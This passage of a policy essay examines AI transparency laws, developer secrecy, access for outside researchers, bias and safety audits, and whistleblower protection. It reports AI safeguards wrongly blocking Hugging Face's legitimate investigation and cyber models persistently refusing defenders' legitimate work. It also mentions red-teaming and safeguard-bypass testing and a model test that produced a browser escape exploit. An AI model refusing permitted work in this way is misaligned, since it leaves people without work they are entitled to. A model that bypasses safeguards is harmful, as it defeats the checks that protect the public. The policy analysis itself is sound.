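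*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives companies an average score of 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

The average score fell partly because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would be about 45, still well below 58. This edition came out before AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could enforce the EU's requirement for training-data summaries, so it cannot show whether those laws work.

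A single score can hide which of the two demands a company meets. A company with 50 points might publish detailed safety tests and almost nothing about its data, or the reverse, so anyone interested in one kind of harm needs to look at the separate indicators.

### Where the two demands meet

Training data can help explain both biased outputs and hazardous knowledge. If a model performs badly for Maltese speakers, a record of how much Maltese text it was trained on would help researchers find out why. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI mentions only "substantial representation across EU official languages", which is too vague for that purpose.

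The best evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from experiments that change the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Developers therefore still have to test a model's capabilities, even though training records can help explain its knowledge.

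Current training-data summaries reveal little about how developers handle hazardous knowledge. The EU template covers the removal of illegal content, but most biology papers are legal. OpenAI mentions "safety filtering" without specifying what it removed. If the template also required developers to name the categories of lawful but hazardous material they had filtered out, the summary could help address both present harms and catastrophic risk. A list of the actual papers would have to go to a regulator in confidence, because an attacker could use it as a reading list.

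A few organisations already work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit concerned with technological safety, joined 28 scholars and civil society groups in a brief defending AB 2013 against xAI. They compare the training data summaries the law requires to ingredient labels, and mention artists' pay, personal data and images of child abuse. Rashkovich, a lawyer on the brief, also co-wrote *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), which points out that researchers found such images in a widely used dataset because outsiders could inspect it. This example supports access to datasets more than it supports AB 2013, since a high-level summary would probably not have revealed the images.

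### Where they part

A company can comply with one kind of disclosure and resist the other. The day after it sued over AB 2013, xAI published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires. Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but the Dublin group could not find an EU training-data summary for that model. Pleias, which has the best training-data grades, builds models far too small for SB 53 to cover.

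Legislators can also require one kind of disclosure without the other. Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28, 2024, and the next day vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill on the same subject. This sequence shows that a state can pass a "transparency" law that requires only one of the two kinds of disclosure people mean by the word, though it does not prove that Newsom traded one for the other. An earlier federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have let the Federal Trade Commission decide what the reports had to contain, and therefore which kind of disclosure to require.

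### Whether disclosure changes anything

Critics object that publishing information achieves little unless someone can check it and act on it. Guha and colleagues argue that an agency needs technical expertise and enough staff to decide what to request and to verify the answers. The EU's AI Office can order a company to correct its training data summary, but the Commission does not audit the underlying content, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

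Social media companies' transparency reports show how AI disclosure could fall short. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*). The companies largely chose what to measure, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures. Voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply. Some critics also thought the money spent on the reports should have gone to reducing harm.

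Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure works better when someone other than the company decides what it must report. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X had to report its content moderators by language. It had more than 2,000 whose primary language was English but at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Polish and Hebrew. Regulators and users could see from these figures where moderation was likely to fail, although reporting them did not oblige X to hire anyone.

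Disclosure can also create legal risk for a company that lies. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the eight states suing OpenAI base their case mainly on its public claims that its products were safe. But someone has to discover that a statement is false, which usually takes an insider, an auditor or a court order.

Disclosures are most useful when readers can act on them without trusting the developer. For example, a publisher that saw its domain on a list of crawled sites could immediately ask for a licence. A claim that a model's safeguards passed the developer's tests is much harder to use, because checking it requires access to the model.

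## Secrecy to prevent misuse, and what it costs outside scrutiny

Developers often refuse outsiders that access and withhold test results and technical details, arguing that attackers could use them. When a company is unsure how dangerous a detail is, waiting seems safer because it can release the detail later but cannot undo publication. But if the detail would have revealed that a product discriminates against people or injures them, a later release does not help those already harmed. Waiting also has less benefit once attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

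### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent prose, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Larger versions followed in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own model of the same size. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given others time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and one case is not enough to tell which.

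The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, design and training methods. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons, so readers could not tell which one explained each omission.

By 2026 the concern was cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), while OpenAI offered special cyber models to a wider group of vetted users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a later model, GPT-6 Astra, built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

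OpenAI responded by restricting Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got Astra first, on September 3, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days.

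A researcher can therefore still test whether Astra treats job applicants fairly, whereas in early 2019 only people OpenAI had chosen could test the full GPT-2 at all.

### What developers withhold

Restricting access to the model itself probably protects the public most, because it keeps some attackers from using the model and lets the company monitor everyone who does. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems the company controls.

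The same controls can hinder victims investigating an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

Some parts of a test's results are safer to publish than others. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing those percentages barely helps an attacker, but publishing the wording of the requests that succeeded would help a great deal. OpenAI also built an internal test from 20 recent software flaws because it worried that material from a public test had contaminated its results. Keeping test questions private for that reason is sensible even if no attacker would want them, but outsiders who see only the score cannot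 judge whether the questions were hard or the marking was fair.

The case for hiding security details is strongest when the secrecy has an end date. During that internal test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Keeping the flaws secret until the maintainers fix them protects everyone who uses the software. Secrecy about a company's own defences has no natural end date. For example, OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but readers have to take that claim on trust.

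*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts a wartime precedent for keeping research methods secret. In 1940 physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers that could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it in favour of heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The secrecy helped because it left their mistake uncorrected. Secrecy at AI laboratories can also leave mistakes uncorrected when people are trying to make systems safer, because a flaw in an unpublished training method is harder for outsiders to find.

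Some people want the US government to classify dangerous AI research the way it classifies nuclear research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat this as a "prior restraint", a ban imposed before publication. Such a ban is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A company that keeps its own methods secret does not have to meet that standard.

### Testers who have no interest in weapons

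Rules against misuse, such as cyberattacks, often also apply to people who want to examine an AI system for other reasons. A bias researcher may want to send a model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A journalist may want to check whether an image generator copies films. The family of an injured user may need the exact version of the model that gave the harmful advice, which the company may since have changed or retired.

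Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven companies. Leading developers' terms prohibited much of the testing that exposes a model's flaws, including attempts to bypass safeguards or to produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. Companies could close the accounts of researchers who broke these terms, or sue them. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, the account of an artist who showed that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

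Journalists also face legal risk. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the company argued that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues also say that researchers have an incentive to study milder problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, and to share findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who never started because of the terms, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. So the terms deter some research, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

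*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, a review from January 2026, found that terms still differed greatly between companies. It said that Anthropic's limits on inferring people's emotions could hinder research on subjects such as loneliness, and that the company's ban on deceptive techniques leaves psychologists unsure whether their experiments are allowed, since these often involve deception.

A broad ban on provoking bad outputs may make a weapons recipe harder to extract, but it also stops people from discovering that a model gives racist advice. Restricting only the dangerous function, as OpenAI did with Astra, avoids most of this conflict.

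### Redaction clauses in frontier laws

The American frontier AI laws require developers to publish safety documents but let them redact parts. The table compares the redaction clauses in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the final RAISE Act (New York State Senate's *S. 8828*), the Illinois rules for audit reports (as described in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), and the EU's voluntary code of practice.

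| Rule | What the developer may remove | Who has the full version | Who can act on a bad redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets; details that would endanger the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | The developer, for five years | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The developer, for five years | Attorney General |
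| Illinois SB 315, audit reports | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The developer, while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards | Attorney General |
| EU code of practice | Commercially sensitive information; details that would weaken safeguards | The developer and the AI Office | European Commission |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that in Illinois even the regulators receive the redacted copy of the audit report. California and New York don't give officials routine access to the unredacted documents either. An attorney general could try to get an unredacted copy in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redactions hid something important.

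Nobody else can challenge a redaction in court, because none of the three laws gives private citizens a right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A journalist or an injured user can read the explanation that California and New York require for a redaction, but the developer has to give it only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can decide that the explanation is also too sensitive to publish.

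In 2025 New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the act, which would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Lawmakers dropped both provisions when they aligned the act with California's. The state's new oversight office could restore part of what they dropped, because it may add reporting and publication duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

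Suppose an audit finds that a model's safeguard against helping with toxins failed in 30 of 200 tests. The developer protects the public by redacting the 30 successful prompts from the published report. If it also redacts the 15% failure rate, it mainly protects itself, because an attacker would learn little from that figure but a hospital choosing a model would learn a lot. A regulator with the full report could distinguish the two redactions and order the developer to restore the failure rate.

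### Access schemes and their record

**Tiered access** gives vetted users functions that the public cannot have. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often models in its own scheme complete a set of advanced cyber requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which security researchers had criticized for persistent refusals, completed 57.3%. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in the top tier, Daybreak Red, completes 95.0%. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completes 1.5%, and users in the middle tier, Daybreak Blue, get 2.0%, so the middle tier is of almost no use for this kind of work.

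The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures how often the model cooperates, not whether the vetting keeps attackers out. The scheme is also limited to security work, so it doesn't help someone studying discrimination. Older programmes for other researchers have a poor reputation. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get in, and some applicants never heard back.

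**Secure research environments** let approved people study sensitive material on a controlled system without taking a copy away. Researchers studying the 2020 US election got access to Meta's user data through the University of Michigan. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because it depended on Meta's consent. A similar facility for AI could let researchers inspect a model's parameters, or rerun an old version that had injured someone. It would need a rule against developers vetoing projects because the results might embarrass them.

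Longpre and colleagues propose two **safe harbours** to protect researchers who test in good faith. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who follow set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly, avoiding other people's private data, and keeping dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical one, the company also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals afterwards.

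An attacker could pose as a researcher, so the proposal withdraws protection from anyone who breaks the rules. This works well for tests of bias or hate speech, where an impostor does limited damage before someone notices. Approval in advance makes more sense for tests that could yield help with a pathogen, because punishing the impostor later does not recover the information.

By March 2024 several companies had safe harbours for researchers, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide which researchers were acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that outside pressure can work. A request to exempt this kind of research from US copyright law failed in October 2024. Companies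 also cannot promise immunity from prosecution, so researchers who test whether a system generates illegal images may need a law to protect them.

Under **confidential filing**, companies send sensitive information to a regulator instead of publishing it. California's emergency office, for example, receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their AI models, and must restrict them to staff who need them. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so they don't help people studying bias. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the scheme works, because the law doesn't require a public report on the summaries.

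### Pretext or real need

Critics suspect that developers use misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Some restrictions plainly have little to do with attackers. Midjourney threatened in its terms to pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money, and Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. Even the cyber restrictions have a commercial side, since access is easier to sell when the public cannot have it, and Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

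Defenders of secrecy can point to the Claude accounts and to what Astra did in testing. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it would have had less reason to do if misuse were only a pretext. The refusals also annoyed customers it hoped to win. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

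A company can have both motives, so it makes more sense to test each restriction than to ask whether the company is sincere. An experiment could give two groups of security professionals the same task in a sealed environment and show the withheld details to only one group. If the details made no difference, withholding them would not protect anyone. A restriction that is really needed should also cover only the hazardous material and end when the hazard does, for instance when engineers fix the flaw or the same information becomes public. Safety is more likely to be a pretext if the company also blocks research on bias or copyright, or sells customers what it refuses to equally trustworthy academics.

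Astra's restrictions do fairly well on scope, but no one can judge whether OpenAI favours customers until it publishes its admission criteria and the kinds of applicant it rejected. An independent reader could test redactions more directly by comparing the full documents with the published ones. If developers removed bad results more often than good results of the same technical detail, that would be strong evidence that preventing misuse was a pretext. In the United States, regulators would first need the right to see the removed material.

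## Independent audits

An independent auditor can examine material that a developer keeps from the public and report whether the developer's claims about it are true. People in both AI ethics and AI safety call for audits, but they often mean different kinds of work. One auditor might test whether hiring software favours men, while another tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

### The parts of an audit

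Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed audit systems in fields from accounting to nursing homes. They describe an audit as a comparison between how something performs and a clear statement of how it should perform. Six parts determine how much that comparison is worth:

- The standard is what the auditor checks the system against. "Is there bias?" is too vague, so Raji and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act.
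- Access is what the auditor may examine, such as data, internal records, staff and the system itself. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.
- The test is the calculation, experiment or review of records that the auditor carries out.
- The report sets out the findings. Its value depends on who can read it and how much the company can remove.
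- Independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what else the auditor sells to the company.
- The consequence is what happens to a company that fails, which may be a fine, a delayed release or nothing.

Raji and colleagues think an outside audit may be no different from a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has to do little in response.

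### A bias audit under Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Under the law, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

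The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose 200 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 from the first group and 100 from the second. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, which fails the 80% rule in US employment guidance. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city does not require employers to act on the results, so an employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool.

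The ratio could still help a rejected applicant sue. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise disparate-impact claims expressly. An audit with bad results can therefore hurt an employer, but only through a different law, and that risk gives the employer a reason not to publish the audit.

Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose the tool also assessed 100 people who did not state their ethnic group. If they all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected every one, that group's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 300, or 20%, and its impact ratio would be 0.4. If it selected them all instead, the rate would be 160 ÷ 300, or about 53%, and the ratio would be 1.07. The true ratio could therefore be much worse than the published 0.6, or show a slight advantage for the first group.

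Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *Auditing the Audits* for the 116 audits they found, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and 53% had at least one published impact ratio below 0.8. Where auditors said how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which Gerchick and colleagues consider unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

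The choice of measure can also hide discrimination. When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Those shares could be equal for two groups, yet an employer that interviews only the top 5% of candidates could still interview a much smaller share of one group.

Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own data. They may also use test data when real data are scarce. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits could not show how the real tool treats people.

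### Compliance and enforcement in New York

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software counts as an automated decision tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

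New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

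The department relied on complaints, which are a poor way to find discrimination because applicants see only their own rejection. The people most likely to suffer discrimination may also be less likely to complain. Raji and colleagues cite research on a 311 system that found residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets.

Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's workforce of 450, and in September 2026 the department announced a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. They should be able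 to check an impact ratio, but they will also work on pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay.

### Two audits for catastrophic risk

A dangerous-capability evaluation is an experiment on the model. For example, testers might give 50 people with little hacking experience a copy of a company network and ask them to break in. If 5 succeed with ordinary tools and 20 of a similar group of 50 succeed with the model's help, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, and that increase of 30 percentage points is a measure of marginal risk. The testers should run the experiment both with and without the model's safeguards, because a result with safeguards does not show what someone who stole the model could do without them.

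The result of a test for dangerous capabilities depends heavily on the testers' skill and effort. If they give up early or use poor prompts, a dangerous model will look safe. A bias audit is more routine because the selection rates are already in the employer's records.

An auditor of a safety framework checks whether the developer kept its own promises. Suppose the framework requires staff to run a hacking test before every release, and requires the head of security to approve any model that raises the success rate by more than 20 points. The auditor can look up when the test took place, what the results were and who approved the release. If staff skipped the test for one model, the developer fails, even if that model was harmless. But the auditor does not have to decide whether 20 points was a sensible limit, and would struggle to fail a developer that promised only "appropriate" testing.

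| Part | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Safety-framework audit in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A formula for impact ratios, with no pass mark | Usually a danger threshold that the developer sets | The developer's framework and its publication duties |
| Access | Applicants' results, race and sex | The model, ideally with and without safeguards | Internal records, including unredacted documents |
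| Test | Compare selection rates between groups | Attempt harmful tasks in a sealed environment | Compare what staff did with what the framework promised |
| Report | Summary on the employer's website | Often only a summary in a system card | Summary and redacted report on the developer's website |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The developer, unless a government runs the test | The developer |
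| Consequence of failure | None under this law; possible discrimination claims | Whatever the developer's framework promises | The state can seek civil penalties |

### What the three audits can share

A single accreditation office could serve all three types of audit. It could register auditors, check them for conflicts of interest, investigate complaints and remove those who cheat. An independence rule, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result, works for both hiring software and weapons tests, as does a legal right to the company's records.

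Audits for present harms and audits for catastrophic risk could also carry the same liability for false reports. An auditor who certifies a weapons test that never took place deceives the people who rely on the report, as does one who passes off random numbers as applicants' scores. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results, but the ban on false statements in the same section of its act applies only to developers.

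The tests require different skills. A statistician who can calculate an impact ratio may not know whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and a virologist may know nothing about employment law. The accreditation office would need to approve auditors for particular subjects, as medical boards certify doctors in surgery or psychiatry.

Security clearance is also a poor requirement to impose on all auditors. Someone who tests whether a model can help build nuclear or biological weapons may need to see classified information, but a bias auditor does not. Requiring clearance of everyone would exclude many civil rights experts without making anyone safer.

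The audits also cannot share a metric. An impact ratio compares groups of people, so it cannot measure whether a model can design a toxin. Rare failures also matter more in audits for catastrophic risk. A hiring tool that makes one odd decision in 1,000 may still be fair overall, while a model that gives out a working weapons recipe once in 1,000 attempts is very dangerous.

### Illinois's annual audits

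Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The act requires the auditor to have relevant technical expertise and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder to write an accurate report.

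The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but the developer is legally required to follow the framework, so the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

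These audits cover only catastrophic risk. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, covers AI discrimination at work. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell employees when they use it. Job applicants in Illinois therefore have a right against discriminatory uses of AI, but no auditor's report to support a claim. Local Law 144 does not itself give applicants that right, so they must rely on other laws for it.

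If Congress enacts audit duties like those in the FRONTIER Act, Illinois officials could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of the state's, provided the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

### California's auditor registry and the White House Accord

In 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As of March 2026, the AB 1405 bill also contained rules on conflicts of interest and a process for reporting auditors' misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

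The two laws could address both present harms and catastrophic risk, because "state law" includes California's discrimination statutes as well as SB 53. However, they seem to regulate audits more than require them. SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so even a good registry may have few audits to improve unless companies volunteer for them or the legislature requires them.

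A state that offers legal protection in return for certification, as an earlier version of SB 813 proposed, needs strict auditors, because a carelessly issued certificate could stop an injured person from getting compensation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes the accord as voluntary. The government cannot enforce it in court, so a company that ignored a bad audit could be embarrassed but would not be fined.

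| Measure | Discrimination | Catastrophic risk | Does it require an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Yes, by race and sex in hiring and promotion | No | Yes, every year |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Potentially | Potentially | Apparently not |
| White House Accord | Not its main concern | Probably | Only as a voluntary promise |

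Under the test set out earlier, the New York City and Illinois laws are independent measures, while California's laws are the most likely to become a shared instrument.

### Captured auditors

Critics say auditors will go easy on the companies that hire them, and evidence from other industries supports this. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the firms they audited did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before.

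Auditors have a greater conflict of interest when they also sell other services to the same client. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. After the scandal, Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

AI companies have already influenced their own audits. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped decide what questions its auditors would ask. Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of an audit it commissioned and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

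Independence rules are the usual answer to this conflict of interest, and Illinois's would stop the crudest abuses, such as paying a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and there are only a few large developers. An auditor that earned its income equally from five of them would lose a fifth of it by offending one. The act also does not clearly prevent an auditor from selling consulting services to a developer it audits.

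A state could solve most of this by charging every large developer a fee and using the money to pay auditors that a regulator assigns. Raji and colleagues favour arrangements of this kind. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, but far less than it would need to do every audit itself. Forcing companies to change auditors regularly has less support because, although a new auditor may notice things the previous one missed, it has to learn how a complicated company works.

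### Missing standards

NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed Illinois's bill, arguing that this work had no audit standards or certified auditors, according to the blog Anintent. The bill still passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. NetChoice had a point, because the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any for frontier AI.

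A precise formula does not solve the problem either. New York's Local Law 144 requires auditors to divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

But the lack of standards is a weaker objection to framework audits than to capability evaluations. An auditor can check whether a promised test took place without settling how best to measure a model's knowledge of virology. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and California could use that time to develop common rules for conflicts of interest, record-keeping and reports. Those rules would also suit bias audits. Standards for capability tests will take longer to develop, and lawmakers should be slower to attach automatic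 penalties to the results of those tests.

### False assurance

A company can use a passed audit to make a product seem safer or fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public report did not give the number of applicants in each group. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised a perfect accuracy score across demographic groups. Raji and colleagues object that the score did not reflect how the company had obtained people's photographs.

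Even an honestly conducted test can miss a rare failure. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 suitable requests, an auditor who makes 300 such requests has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The auditor would need to make about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A million such requests from the public would produce about 1,000 failures.

Auditors can also miss harms that nobody told them to measure. Until 2019, the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed the problem, NIST found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The Illinois act covers only catastrophic risk, so an auditor could likewise give an excellent report to a developer whose chatbot encourages teenagers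 to harm themselves.

Annual audits also go out of date. A developer may release several models between audits, and a capability test on the old model shows little about the new one. A framework audit stays useful for longer, since the same staff and procedures usually handle the next release. But a company may behave better when it expects an inspection. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals that patients found cleaner during inspection periods. Such temporary improvements are less likely to mislead an auditor who reads records from the whole year than one who visits for a week.

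Audits are still useful despite these limits, because a failed audit can reveal a problem that nobody outside the company knew about. The main danger is that people will treat a passed audit as proof that a system is safe or unbiased. A law could forbid companies to advertise audits that way. It could also require each report to state on its first page which version of the system the auditor tested, how many tests the auditor ran, and which harms the auditor did not examine.

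## Protection for whistleblowers

An auditor may never learn that a developer skipped a safety test, but the engineers responsible for the test will know. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report misconduct, but most protect only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what could go wrong with AI is legal.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Private-sector staff depend on statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws. Most state laws also require a suspected violation, though New York's does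 not.

This gap in protection matters more for catastrophic risk than for present harms. Discrimination, fraud and privacy breaches usually break some law, so employees who report them are often protected. No general American law forbids a company from training a model that might escape its control, so employees who warn about that risk are more exposed. Some present harms are also legal, such as a chatbot feeding a lonely user's delusions, and employees who warn about those are equally exposed.

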